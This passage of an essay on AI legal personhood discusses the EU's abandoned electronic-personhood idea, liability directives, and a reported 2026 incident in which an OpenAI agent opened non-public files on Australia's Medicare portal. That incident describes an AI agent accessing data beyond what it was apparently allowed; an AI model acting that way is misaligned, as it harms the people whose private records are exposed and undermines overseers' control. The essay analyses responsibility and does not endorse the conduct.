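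A company is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, and no court asks whether it has free will in any of the senses philosophers dispute. A robot could be a legal person in the same way if it had money or insurance to pay with. Although the proposal referred to robots that make autonomous decisions, a robot could be required to pay for damage without deserving to suffer for it.

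The obvious difficulty is where the robot would get the money. Suppose the maker of the pharmacy agent turns it into an electronic person and gives it an account with 10,000 euros, and the agent then does a million euros' worth of harm. If the victims can sue only the agent, the maker has limited its own loss to 10,000 euros. If they can also sue the maker, it is not clear what the agent's personhood adds. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood, partly because they feared that manufacturers would use it to escape responsibility.

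The Commission never proposed a law to create electronic persons. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said any reform should start by making clear that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The 2024 directive then put liability on manufacturers and other businesses. Europe thus abandoned the only one of these three ideas that would have made a machine legally answerable. The strongest objection to it was about who would end up paying, and Europe dropped it without finding out whether any machine was a moral agent.

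### The agent and the Medicare portal

In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later answered for its response to the incident at a parliamentary hearing.

People naturally say that the agent opened the files, just as they might say that Omar opened a colleague's letter. This treats the agent as the cause of what happened and perhaps as something with a goal, which Floridi, List and Johnson could each accept in their own way. It doesn't imply that the agent knew the files were private, or that it deserves anything for opening them. We would need to know much more about the agent to say that it knew, and to settle part of the free will dispute to say that it deserves anything.

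The hearing was about the company. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen that the agent would open those files, in which case Matthias would say nobody there was responsible for that. But the company's staff decided whom to tell in response, how soon and how much, and they could give their reasons and promise to do better next time. A member of parliament who thinks free will is an illusion could ask them the same questions as one who doesn't, and would have the same use for the answers.
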